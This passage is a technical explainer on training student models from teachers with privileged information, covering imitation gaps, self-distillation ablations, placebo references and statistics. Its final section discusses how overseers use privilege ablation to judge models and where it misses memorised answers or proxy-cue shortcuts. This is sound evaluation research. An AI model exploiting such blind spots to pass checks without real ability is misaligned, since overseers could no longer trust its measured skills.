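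The perfect teacher's student chooses between "left" and "right" at random on every step until one end comes into view, because until then the teacher is equally likely to advise either. This random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to get N − i squares from its starting point. The student then knows where the goal is and walks straight there, as the teacher would, which takes N more steps on average.

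| Corridor | Teacher (N) | Search (2N − i) | Averaged student ((N − i)² + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 4, i = 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| N = 10, i = 1 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| N = 100, i = 1 | 100 | 199 | 9,901 |
| N = 100, i = 50 | 100 | 150 | 2,600 |

The teacher's advice is correct on every square. The student has reached the minimum of its loss, so more advice would not help. The student still has trouble because the teacher never needs to search and so never demonstrates how to do it.

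Weihs and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional version of the task, varying how far the teacher could see and giving it the best policy for that range. For each pairing of teacher and student, they trained 25 students and ran each one on 200 episodes. When the teacher saw exactly as far as the student, the student came close to the best possible result for its range. When the teacher saw even slightly further, the student did much worse. The widest gaps did not always do the most damage, which Weihs and colleagues attribute to the training process, in which the student's own changing behaviour determines which situations it trains on.

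*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the missing search with a variant of an old puzzle. Behind one door is gold, worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger, worth −100. Listening at the doors reduces the reward by 1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. An expert that already knows opens the right door at once. Its imitator sees experts open each door half the time and does the same. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the imitator scores −45 on average, while an agent that listens first scores 9.

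Imitation can also leave out a safe alternative. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, one of four doors pays 1 but opens only with a long code. Of the other three, one pays 2 and two pay −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always goes for the 2, so its student picks among those three doors at random, for an average of about −0.67. Rewards can't easily repair this afterwards, because the student would have to unlearn its habit and then hit on the code by chance. (A method that imitates the teacher only where the student can reproduce its action did reach 1.)

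### A teacher that repeats a hidden bit

In the corridor, the student at least learns what to do once it can see an end. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which the student learns nothing. The student must write T bits and succeeds if they are all the same. Before training, it writes each bit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1 − T), or 1 in 512 for ten bits.

The teacher sees the student's complete response, including the last bit, B, and its rule is to output B at every position. If it wrote its own response, it would output B ten times and succeed every time. But in on-policy distillation, the trainer computes the teacher's probabilities on the student's text, at a point where the student has not yet written B. Among responses with the same beginning, half end in 0 and half in 1, so the average teacher splits its probability evenly, as the student already does. Any single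 response pulls the student towards 0 or 1, but these pulls cancel on average. The divergence between teacher and student is log 2, about 0.69, at every position, and all of it is mutual information.

The task is easy without hidden information, because the student could choose its first bit at random and then keep copying it. It would have learned to do this from the same teacher if it had trained on the teacher's text, where a response that begins with 0 always continues with 0. The average teacher depends on which histories occur in training, because it averages over the cases in which h came up.

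Training on the teacher's own walks would backfire in the corridor. The teacher's first step is always toward the goal, so the student would learn to keep going in whichever direction it started. Half the time it would reach the empty end, a situation its training never covered.

Feng and colleagues also prove what does get through. Let Q(h, a) be the probability of success if the student takes action a at h and then carries on as it did before training. A teacher's advice can be scored by how much it raises the expected value of Q, and the average teacher's score is the average of the individual teachers' scores:

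$$\sum_a \left(\bar q(a\mid h) - \pi_0(a\mid h)\right)Q(h,a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \left(q(a\mid h,U) - \pi_0(a\mid h)\right)Q(h,a)\,\middle|\,h\right]$$

Here π₀ is the student before the update. If following the advice helps, on average, a student that then continues alone, the averaging preserves that help. For example, after "We need two numbers that add up to 7 and", the advice "multiply" helps because the student is more likely to finish the problem once it has written that word. In the bit task, a student that follows the teacher for one position and then goes back to random bits gains nothing on average, because the teacher's success depends on having B at every step.

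### One decision with unequal stakes

The search and bit-repeating tasks both take several steps. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with a single decision, so the student has no chance to gather information. There are two states and two actions. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives none. In the second, action 2 gives a small reward ε, say 0.01, and action 1 gives none. The expert sees the state and always takes the rewarded action.

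The student sees one of two signals. One occurs only in the second state, so the student can copy the expert when it sees that signal. The other leaves the two states equally likely, so the student learns to take each action half the time. Its expected payoff after that signal is (1 + ε)/4, or about 0.25, whereas always taking action 1 would earn 0.5. The expert's choices show which action is best in each state but not how much payoff the wrong action loses, and the loss function penalizes a mistake that reduces the payoff by 1 the same as one that reduces it by 0.01.

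Cai and colleagues state the result for a family of divergences that includes both directions of the KL. But their proof doesn't cover reverse KL, because an expert that is certain in each state makes that loss infinite for every student. The conclusion still holds for reverse KL if the expert leaves the same small probability on the wrong action in both states, since the geometric mean is then also an even split.

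They also identify a condition, the *deterministic filter condition*, under which distillation provably works. The first observation must determine the first state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. A student can then track the hidden state exactly, one step at a time, even if no single observation reveals it.

Their algorithm builds the student from an expert, which learns to act given the true state, and a decoder, which learns to infer that state from the student's observations and actions. If the decoder makes a mistake in at most a fraction δ of episodes, the student's expected reward is at most Hδ below the expert's, where H is the number of steps in an episode and the reward at each step is at most 1. The data and computing time needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

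### A robot that works out the ground from its own steps

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this two-part design to control a four-legged robot that has no camera and has to walk on surfaces it can't identify in advance. Training has two stages, both in a simulator.

1. A walking policy learns by trial and error. Its input includes eight numbers that summarise 17 hidden quantities, such as the load on the robot's back, the friction of the ground and the strength of each motor. The policy and the summary develop together, so the summary comes to hold whatever the policy finds useful.
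2. An adaptation module learns to predict the eight numbers from the robot's last half-second of states and actions, with the true values as targets. During this stage the module's own predictions steer the robot, so the data include stumbles as well as smooth walking.

On the real robot, the module's estimate replaces the true summary. The method works because the same command moves a leg differently on ice, on sand or under a heavy load. When the robot crossed oiled plastic, parts of the estimate changed as its feet began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot got across in 90 per cent of attempts.

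Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, under conditions slightly more extreme than those in training.

| Policy | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Sees the true summary | 76.2 |
| Estimates the summary (RMA) | 73.5 |
| Trained without hidden information | 62.4 |
| Estimates the hidden quantities themselves | 56.5 |
| Trained with the summary, used without the module | 52.1 |

The last row shows that the walking policy depends on its extra input, but not what privileged training added, because the policy was never meant to work without that input. The policy trained without hidden information is the right baseline for measuring that gain. RMA beats it by 11.1 points, about 80 per cent of the privileged policy's lead over the same baseline.

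Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the privileged stage, because the policy in that row also lacks the half-second of history. Kumar and colleagues tried giving the history directly to a single policy and reported unnatural gaits and poor performance, but gave no figures. The privileged stage probably mattered, but we can't tell from the table alone how much.

Estimating the hidden quantities themselves did worse than using no hidden information. Different combinations of those quantities can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so half a second of walking isn't always enough to distinguish them. The student doesn't need to distinguish them if the correct step is the same for each. The mutual information in the loss likewise measures uncertainty about the teacher's *action*, so a student may remain uncertain about much of U without doing any worse.

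### How far does recoverability go?

Robert and Qader argue from robotics that, in general, privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when deployed, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. This rule explains why a camera could replace the simulator's map in *Learning by Cheating*, and why the walker in the corridor fails. They add that work on OPSD has largely ignored the older robotics research. The rule is a good first approximation, but it needs some qualifications.

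Whether a student can recover the teacher's extra information depends on what the student does. The student in the corridor can find the goal by walking to one end, and the student facing the tiger can locate it by listening. Both have to go out of their way for the information, which their teachers never do. The robot learns about the ground by walking, which it would do anyway, but it only learns about ground it has already touched. It managed a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of attempts, and Kumar and colleagues suggest adding vision for such obstacles.

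The rule also applies more to copying actions than to learning predictions. In Yang and colleagues' linear model of ranking, a teacher with privileged features made the student more accurate, even though the student could never recover those features. When the task is to predict how likely a purchase is, averaging is harmless because the student should predict exactly the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the student can't see. Averaging doesn't work for actions such as "go left" and "go right", which have no sensible average.

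Information can also be recoverable in principle but out of a particular student's reach. If every maths problem in a training set comes with one reference, the problem determines U, the mutual information is zero, and the average teacher is the same as the teacher, so an ideal student would lose nothing. Feng and colleagues show that, under forward KL, limiting the student changes how closely it can approach this target but not the target itself.

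A student may be unable to learn an answer from its teacher if it has to give that answer before writing any working. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, and a teacher with the solution will put nearly all its probability on "83" right after "The factors are". A student that has written no working has to find the factors in the computation for a single token. If it can't, it can't distinguish 8,051 from many other four-digit numbers, and the best it can do is average the teacher's answers over all of them. With room to write first, it might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

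Estimates of the hidden conditions can also be good enough for one student but not for another. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to two-legged robots, which are less stable than four-legged ones, and reports that the walking policy can perform poorly when the estimate is imperfect.

Missing information and insufficient ability look much the same in a training log, because the loss is the sum of a term for each, and either term can keep it from reaching zero. Making the student larger, or giving it more room to reason before it answers, can reduce only the term for insufficient ability.

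## How is the privilege removed, and what does each comparison measure?

The training loss does not show what a student learned from the reference, so experimenters compare the student's test scores with and without the reference. They can do this in several ways, which can give very different results for the same student.

### Three advantages

The largest difference usually comes from comparing the teacher with and without the privilege. This measures the *teacher's advantage*, which is how much better a model does while it has the privilege. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave a frozen Qwen3-8B 35 hard maths problems that it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. In new attempts, its accuracy was 0 per cent with the problem alone, 1.4 per cent with another problem's solution in the prompt, and 58.6 per cent with the right solution.

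The *student's gain* is the student's score after training minus its score before, with no reference in the prompt either time. Papers that introduce a training method usually report this number. The *reference contribution* is the score of a student trained with the reference minus the score of a student trained identically without it. Zhang and colleagues separate the two because a thinking teacher can improve a direct-answering student even without a reference.

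The following scores are invented.

| Model | Reference shown at test? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 50 |
| Student trained reference-free | No | 56 |
| Student trained with the reference | No | 58 |
| Student trained with the reference | Yes | 90 |

The student gains 8 points (58 − 50). Distillation alone gives 6 of them (56 − 50), so the reference contributes the other 2 (58 − 56). Another 32 points (90 − 58) appear only while the reference is in the prompt, so they are unavailable in use.

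If the reference-free student had scored 50 and the other scores were the same, the gain would still be 8 and the unavailable part would still be 32, but distillation alone would add nothing and the reference would contribute all 8 points. If the reference-free student had scored 60, the reference's contribution would be −2, because the student would have improved by 8 points with the reference and by 10 without it. The other three scores are the same in all of these cases, so measuring them more precisely can't replace the reference-free run.

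### Withholding the information at test time

The ablation that takes the least compute needs no new training. An experimenter tests one model with and without the privileged information, holding the weights, problems and sampling settings constant. In OPSD the student never has the reference, so ordinary testing already withholds it. The experimenter has to add the reference to get the 90 in the table.

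The difference of 32 points measures how much the student's score depends on having the reference. We can infer little from it about training unless the base model takes the same two tests. If the base model scored 50 without the reference and 88 with it, most of the trained student's 90 would come from the base model's existing ability to follow a given solution.

Removing the reference can also change the instructions. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) uses the same prompts as Qiu and Agarwal. The prompt with a reference includes instructions to understand each step, avoid copying, explore different approaches and feel free to backtrack. The prompt without one only includes instructions to reason step by step and box the answer. A model might do better with the longer prompt partly because of the advice to backtrack. Keeping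 the advice in both prompts would remove this difference.

A model that learned to rely on an extra input may also do worse without it than a model that never had it. This happened with the walking robot's policy when it was used without its estimate of the ground.

### Retraining with a reference-free teacher

To measure the reference contribution, an experimenter trains a second student from the same weights, on the same problems in the same order, with the same loss, thinking modes and number of steps. The only difference is that the teacher's prompt leaves out the reference. In Qiu and Agarwal's runs, each student went through 3,200 problems once, in 100 updates. The runs they compared also shared random seeds, which fix a program's random choices, for the order of the data, the initial values of the trainable weights and the sampling of responses.

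After the first few updates, the two students inevitably write different responses, so their teachers score different text. This is part of the reference's effect in on-policy training. The reference contribution therefore includes any change in the length or opening of the student's responses, as well as any mathematics the student learned.

The change in instructions affects this comparison too, since the teacher's prompt loses the same advice. The change in prompt length also affects it, sometimes because of how the code pads prompts. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, explain that the OPSD code pads shorter prompts in a batch with blank tokens between the prompt and the response. The model ignores these tokens, but they shift the position from which it scores the response, and the shift can differ between teacher and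 student.

The comparison between two kinds of reference changed a great deal when the blanks were moved to the front. One student's teacher saw the right solutions, and the other's saw solutions to other problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the second student scored 0.8 points higher than the first before the move and 13.3 points higher after it. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the change could be chance, but a difference of this size is a good reason to check the padding.

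### Placebo references

A mismatched reference, which is a worked solution to another problem, acts like a placebo in a drug trial. It has similar notation and style and a clear end, but gives the teacher no information about the student's problem. Ichihara and colleagues point out that a worked solution can change a teacher's predictions about notation, style and where to end, whether or not it solves the student's problem.

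If a student trained with mismatched references scored 57 in the invented example, one of the reference's 2 points would come from having any worked solution in the prompt (57 − 56) and the other from having the right solution (58 − 57).

Shrestha and Tessier make mismatched references by shuffling the solutions so that no problem keeps its own. For science problems, they shuffle within each subject. The prompt still labels the text "a reference solution to this problem" and includes an instruction to derive the same final answer. The wording stays constant, but it now misleads the teacher and could pull it towards a wrong answer. If so, the mismatched reference does harm, and the correct one looks better by comparison than it should.

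Ichihara and colleagues avoid the false instruction by giving the teacher another problem with its solution and stating in the prompt that neither is a solution or a hint for the current problem. This prompt therefore differs in wording and length from the one that contains the right solution. Zhang and colleagues instead match the length of the replacement text. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that swapping the reference in their own version changes everything the teacher reads before the response, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

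Wrong answers make a more precise placebo because they change so little of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues start with a reference of about 13 tokens that contains only the final answer, and substitute another problem's answer. Li and colleagues use problems with whole-number answers and try three changes: rewriting the number in an equivalent form, replacing it by a fixed rule, and replacing it at random. The fixed rule is worth testing separately because a wrong answer can still carry information. If the rule were "add 7", subtracting 7 from the wrong answer would give the right one.

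Ichihara and colleagues compare a correct 204-token example solution with a version of the same length that contains a mistake and ends in a wrong answer. They also tried physics texts as a placebo, but these differ from the mathematical texts in more than subject, and the researchers don't attribute the resulting drop to subject alone.

### Removing the information by degrees

An experimenter can also reduce the reference to see which part of it matters. Shrestha and Tessier compare full solutions, final answers, abstract hints, and long reasoning traces from two models, keeping the rest of the teacher's prompt the same.

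These references can't be ranked from more information to less, because the hints describe a method but leave out the result, which is all that a final answer gives. If a student does better with one of them, that doesn't show whether more or less privilege is better. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by giving all six of their references the same final answer and varying only the explanation, from none to a complete trace averaging 4,916 tokens.

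The explanations still differ in length and in who wrote them. A language model wrote the shorter summaries from the full trace, while the polished solutions came with the dataset. To test the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues also shortened full traces to the length of shorter references. This removes the end of the trace, including the answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

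The set of problems can also change. Shrestha and Tessier kept only the problems for which both trace-writing models reached the right answer, leaving 4,953 of 10,000. They then dropped another 55 from the hint condition because those hints gave away the answer. Their comparison of references therefore covers only problems that the models could solve with help, and its scores are not comparable with scores from training on the full set.

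### Giving the information to both models

The opposite approach is to put the reference in the student's prompt too during training, then test the student without it. Both models have the same information and instructions during training, but if they still differ in thinking mode, the student can learn from that difference.

However, the student's training responses will change. When Qiu and Agarwal gave models the solutions to problems they had failed, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution. A student with the reference in its prompt would presumably copy too, and much of its training would then be on text it could not have written alone. This change could cause a poor score afterwards even if the asymmetry itself had no effect.

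Giving the teacher only the information the student has avoids this problem. In the grid-world experiments of Weihs and colleagues, the student did close to its best when the teacher and student could see equally far. But that teacher had its own policy, suited to its range of vision, so the student could learn from it. The student may have nothing to learn from a frozen copy of itself.

### Why an identical teacher gives zero loss

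Shrestha and Tessier split the teacher's signal into two parts. Let T be the teacher's distribution over the next token with the reference, N the same teacher's distribution without it, and S the student's. Then, for every token,

$$\log T - \log S = (\log T - \log N) + (\log N - \log S)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the reference. The second contains every other difference between the teacher and the student. For Qwen3-8B with a thinking teacher and a direct-answering student, they measured how much of the combined signal each part supplied before training. The reference's share was 0.46 on maths problems and 0.39 on science problems. The two shares must add up to 1, so more than half of the signal came from the difference in thinking mode. (These are shares of the initial push on the student's predictions, and don't translate into shares of the eventual gain.)

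When a reference-free teacher has the same prompt, thinking mode, weights and scoring temperature as its student, both brackets are zero, and so is the initial loss. The gradient is also zero, because the forward KL changes each token's score in proportion to the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. The weights therefore don't change, and the two models are still identical at the next step.

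The reference-free student is therefore the base model. In the invented example, it would score 50, apart from test noise, and the comparison would attribute all 8 points to the reference, including any that a placebo could have produced. The reference-free run is informative only if the teacher and student still differ in some other way, such as thinking mode, or if the teacher is a different model. In Yang and colleagues' product-ranking experiments, for example, the teacher without privileged features had already learned from labelled data, so it could teach the student something.

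When the teacher and student use the same mode, a mismatched reference is the more useful control. Shrestha and Tessier remove the reference when the teacher thinks and the student doesn't, and replace it with a mismatched one when neither thinks.

In practice, the loss may not stay at zero. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a teacher that received only the problem, and turned thinking off for both models. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A loss of exactly zero would have left accuracy unchanged, so the two models' inputs or calculations must have differed somewhere.

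The cap that Zhao and colleagues put on each token's contribution to the loss may have made a small difference much worse. Huang, Li and colleagues prove in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) that lowering the capped loss can move the student's probabilities away from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives the only two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the student gives each 0.5. The ordinary forward KL is about 0.02, and minimizing it moves the student towards 0.6 on the first token. But the first token's term is 0.109, so a cap of 0.05 replaces it with a constant. The total falls to −0.039, and only the second token's term still responds to changes in the student. Raising the second token's probability above 0.5 lowers the loss further, so training moves the student away from the teacher.

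Ichihara and colleagues used a cap of one in a million for this model, so a gap of about that size between the teacher's and the student's probabilities is enough to trigger it. Rounding errors can be larger than that. This explanation for the collapse is only a guess, because Huang and colleagues used a cap of 0.05 and gave the teacher a reference in every run. An experimenter can at least check the loss at the first step of a matched control. If it isn't zero, the teacher and student differ in some unintended way.

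### What a sound comparison needs

A reference contribution is often only a point or two, so small differences in procedure can create one or hide one.

The two students should be compared after the same number of training steps. In Qiu and Agarwal's runs with a thinking teacher and direct answers, the reference contribution was positive after 20 steps and negative after 100. Comparing each student at its own best checkpoint can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested two changes to the loss that seemed to add about four points, but the best checkpoint was at step 25 for both changes and at step 50 for the standard version. When all three stopped at step 25, the lead was less than one point. It is better to choose several step counts in advance and report the results at each.

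The students must also be tested under the same conditions. Shrestha and Tessier tested some trained students with a penalty on repeated tokens that they didn't apply to the base model, so those students' gains over the base combine the effects of training and the penalty. Their comparison of right and mismatched references doesn't have this problem, because both students had the penalty. On one physics test, a failed job left a reference-free student with 5,175 questions while its counterpart had 5,477. Both students must also use the same thinking mode at test time, and Qiu and Agarwal recommend testing in both modes.

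Showing how much a result depends on chance in training requires several training runs per condition. Ichihara and colleagues report four seeds, but these only vary the answers sampled from one trained model, so they don't show how much another student trained the same way would differ. Qiu and Agarwal trained three students per condition for their main comparisons, which is better but still few. Zhang and colleagues trained three or slightly more for their main comparisons and relied on single runs for many others.

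The analysis should compare the students problem by problem. Some problems are hard for every student, and this variation cancels when each student's score is subtracted on the same problem. If scores vary across M problems with standard deviation σ, and the two students' scores have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference in their averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{M}}$$

Ichihara and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between two of their students' scores on 90 problems. If each student's scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is about 0.6 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would raise it to about 6 points, which is too large to detect a contribution of 2 points.

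Zhang and colleagues, like Shrestha and Tessier, calculate their intervals by resampling. They draw a new set of problems at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the students on that set. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval. The interval accounts for random variation in which problems are on the test but not for variation between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues calculate separate intervals across training runs.

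Testing many references makes a false success more likely. If six references contributed nothing and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one 95 per cent interval excluded zero would be 26 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. One of their six references had an uncorrected interval above zero, but its result was not significant after the correction.

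An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the reference contributed nothing. For example, an interval from −3 to +4 points is compatible with a reference that lowers the score by 3 points and with one that raises it by 4, which would be half of an 8-point gain. To claim that a reference makes no practical difference, an experimenter should decide beforehand how small a contribution would be negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that range.

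## When is a vanishing advantage a sign of a shortcut?

An overseer is anyone who has to decide how far to trust a model, such as a developer's safety team or an outside auditor. Privilege ablation seems to give overseers a simple rule: an advantage that disappears without privileged access shouldn't count as a learned ability, because it depended on something the model won't have in use.

Researchers who study privileged teachers mostly write about training methods and don't propose this as a rule for oversight, but some of their examples fit it exactly. In Feng and colleagues' bit-repeating task, the teacher always succeeds because it knows the last bit, but its student gains nothing. With ten bits, an overseer who assumed the student succeeded as often as the teacher would overestimate the student's success rate by almost 100 percentage points.

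*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) has a less artificial example, in which a language model had to find the most frequent artist in some recommendations. With a privileged instruction in its prompt, the model took two turns to fetch the recommendations named in the instruction, count the artists and submit the answer. A student trained to match this behaviour also finished confidently in two turns when run without the instruction. But it hadn't learned which function to call or what to compute, because those choices had come from the instruction.

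### What the rule assumes

The rule depends on three premises: the experimenter removed only information, the evaluation is clean, and the test cases can distinguish a mechanism from another shortcut.

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points out that a reference text contains not only the answer but also an order of steps, a wording and one particular route to the answer. Deleting the reference removes all of these, so it is hard to remove only information. In that paper, swapping one valid reference for another, with the problem and the student's text held fixed, could change the teacher's predictions substantially. Both references gave the same answer, so the change came from how they reached it.

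A clean evaluation uses problems that neither student has trained on and tests both students under the same conditions. Otherwise, a difference in score can come from memorization or from different test settings.

Whether the test cases can separate a mechanism from a shortcut depends on what varies in them. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, make this exact. Suppose a list of factors z, such as an object's shape and its background, determines a picture g(z). A model f relies only on the factors in some set I if changing all the others leaves its prediction alone:

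$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ that agrees with } z \text{ on } I$$

They call any such set a "mechanism", even if it contains only the background. As with the stars and moons, a test in which boats always appear on water can't show which factor a model uses, so the test needs a boat on grass.

Wu and colleagues then planted cues to see what students learn. They stacked a small photograph of an object on a picture of clothing with the same class number, and scrambled a box of pixels whose position also indicated the class. When both the teacher's and the student's training data contained the box, the student learned the box and ignored the two pictures, as its teacher had. In another combination, the student learned to use the clothing, which its teacher had never trained on, because the clothing was correlated with the box in the student's own data. A student can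 therefore match its teacher's outputs using different cues, and a test that keeps all the cues together won't detect this.

### Needed in use, or needed for learning?

The rule applies to an advantage that disappears when the experimenter withholds the privilege at test time. The teacher's advantage is one such case, and another is the 32 points in the invented example that appeared only while the reference was in the prompt.

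Removing the privilege at test time can't erase the student's gain, because the student takes the tests before and after training without it. The gain can only disappear if an experimenter retrains a second student without the privilege, and in that case its disappearance doesn't show that the first student learned a shortcut. Suppose one pupil learns long division from a textbook, and another pupil, who never had the book, doesn't learn it. The first pupil's advantage depended on the book, but she can still divide after handing it back. "Rested on something unavailable" can mean that the model needed the information to learn or that it needs the information to perform. Only the second is a reason to withhold credit.

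Learning with privileged information is supposed to produce gains that depend on having that information during training. If an overseer took an advantage that vanishes after retraining without the information as a sign of a shortcut, they would have to dismiss the four-legged robot's 11-point lead over a policy trained without hidden information, even though the robot was walking on its own sensor readings.

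Privileged information can do more than speed up learning. According to *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), using it in training can let a model succeed at long, difficult tasks it would otherwise fail. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, so a model that never succeeds learns little. Retraining without the information might then remove the entire gain, even if the student had learned a good method.

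*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) shows how this can work for a model that judges research proposals. The teacher knows what happened after each proposal, including experimental results, citations and later papers. It uses this hindsight to examine the student's mistakes and revise the student's written guidance. For example, it may notice that the scoring guide undervalues proposals that extend existing work, and rewrite the guide to distinguish small extensions from real advances in method. The teacher is not allowed to write down that a particular proposal later succeeded. The student needs only a proposal's text to apply the new guide, but the teacher might never have found the fault without hindsight.

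The retraining ablation can show that the privilege caused a gain, but not whether the student learned a method. A student that had memorised answers from its references would also lose its gain. Distinguishing memorisation from a learned method requires new test cases.

If retraining without the privilege leaves the gain intact, the privilege added little and the gain has another source. Ichihara and colleagues found an example with Qwen3-1.7B, using a thinking teacher and a student that answered directly. The base model scored 49.9 per cent on AIME 2024. A student whose teacher was given solutions scored 55.4, and one whose teacher was given only the problem scored about 54.5. Across three competitions, the base model had failed 22 problems in all 48 attempts, and each trained student answered these correctly in only three of 1,056 attempts. The largest gains were on problems that the base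 model already solved some of the time, so the training probably made existing abilities more reliable.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) likewise reports substantial gains when the teacher saw shuffled solutions or worked examples of other problems. In some settings, students of these teachers did better than students whose teachers saw the correct solutions.

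A finding that an advantage "added little" can mislead. If a thinking teacher and a worked solution can each produce the same gain, removing either one leaves the gain in place, and an overseer who removes each in turn could conclude that neither matters. Comparing right and mismatched references with both models in the same thinking mode avoids this, because a difference in mode then can't produce the gain.

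### False alarms

A model can fail without a privileged text because the prompt looks unfamiliar. If every training prompt had a section headed "Reference", the model may handle a prompt without one badly, whatever else it has learned. An additional test keeps the section but fills it with a placebo, such as the solution to another problem. If the score recovers, the drop was caused by removing the section rather than the information in it.

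The same thing can happen when researchers remove part of the *teacher's* prompt and retrain the student. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking off for both models. The base model scored 23.2 per cent on AIME 2024, and the student whose teacher saw the correct solutions scored 30.8. The table gives the scores of students whose teachers saw something else, and how much the correct solutions would seem to contribute with each of those students as the baseline.

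| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Score (%) | Apparent contribution of the right solution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | +29.6 |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 | +25.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | +12.1 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5 | −0.8 |

Judging by the first row, the student's gain depends entirely on the solution, but judging by the last, it doesn't need the right solution at all. The last row is the better comparison, because the first comes from a matched control that collapsed for unexplained reasons. That control should have left the student at its starting point of 23.2 per cent, and losing the solution alone wouldn't explain a fall so far below it.

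The second row shows that a placebo can fail too. The student whose teacher saw the sum 1 + 1 wrote responses averaging 19,029 tokens, compared with 6,979 for the student whose teacher saw varied maths examples. An experimenter who tried only that placebo would have taken it as confirmation of the false alarm. It is safer to try several placebos, and to check the length of the responses as well as their accuracy. (Each row comes from one training run, so the small negative number in the last row means little.)

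Testing with too much data can also cause a false alarm. In the clean-labels problem, Provodin and colleagues' student without a teacher had caught up at 2,000 examples, so an ablation run only at that size would suggest that the teacher didn't help. The extra test is to plot a learning curve by training both students on several amounts of data and for several lengths of time. If the privileged student reaches the same accuracy with fewer examples, the benefit is real, though it only matters where examples are scarce.

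A student can also lose an advantage because the test doesn't give it enough room to work out the missing information, such as the factors of 8,051. Retesting it with more room to reason would reveal this.

### Misses

The rule applies only to advantages that disappear. An advantage that survives may still come from a shortcut, because removing a privileged text rules out only shortcuts that need the text to be present.

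Removing the privileged information doesn't expose a student that has memorised the answers. A student trained to factor 8,051 with the solution in its teacher's prompt may remember 83 and 97. It will then answer correctly without the reference but still be unable to factor 7,031. Robert and Qader expect this risk to grow the more the privileged information presupposes the solution. Detecting memorisation requires an extra test on new problems, or on old ones with the numbers changed.

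Testing on new problems helps only if those problems were not in the training data. Before training on maths problems, Shrestha and Tessier removed any that matched a problem in either of two tests they used, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, ignoring capital letters and spacing. For science, they also removed training problems that shared any run of eight words with a test question. Exact matching misses reworded problems, and even the eight-word check misses a thorough paraphrase. Two of their other tests, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, are newer than the training collection. Dates are more reliable than matching, but a test can be newer than the training collection and still older than some of the base model's training data.

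The third kind of miss involves a proxy cue in the student's own input. Removing information from the teacher leaves such a cue in place, so an experimenter has to change the cue itself. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, did this with small networks that guess which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belongs to. The networks normally take the size, timing and direction of the packets as input, plus summary statistics.

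Abbasi numbered the 102 services and added an input, the cue. With a chosen probability, the cue was the remainder when the service's number is divided by 8, and otherwise it was random. A reliable cue therefore narrows the 102 services to 12 or 13. To measure how much a model relied on the cue, Abbasi scored it once with the correct cue and once with a wrong one. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights every service equally.

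When the cue was reliable 90 per cent of the time, flipping it lowered the teacher's performance by 0.103. It lowered a much smaller student's performance by 0.196 if the student had learned from the teacher and by 0.185 if it had trained without one. Removing the teacher would therefore have made almost no difference to the student's reliance on this shortcut, but the flip test detects that reliance directly.

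Abbasi also checked for overlap by flagging the 1.8 per cent of test connections whose exact packet sequence had appeared in training. Repeating the main analyses without these connections led to the same conclusions. This check usefully complements filtering the training data because it shows whether any remaining overlap affects the result.

### A shortcut that only the teacher could see

In a second version of the experiment, Abbasi trained the teacher with a cue that was reliable either 90 or 100 per cent of the time. The student did not receive the cue but learned from the teacher's soft targets. A comparison student had the same training, except that its teacher's cue was pure noise. Both students therefore learned from soft targets, which can improve a student even if the teacher has no useful extra information. Abbasi registered the predictions before computing the results.

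The two students had the same macro-F1, but their confidence differed. Abbasi measured this by the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

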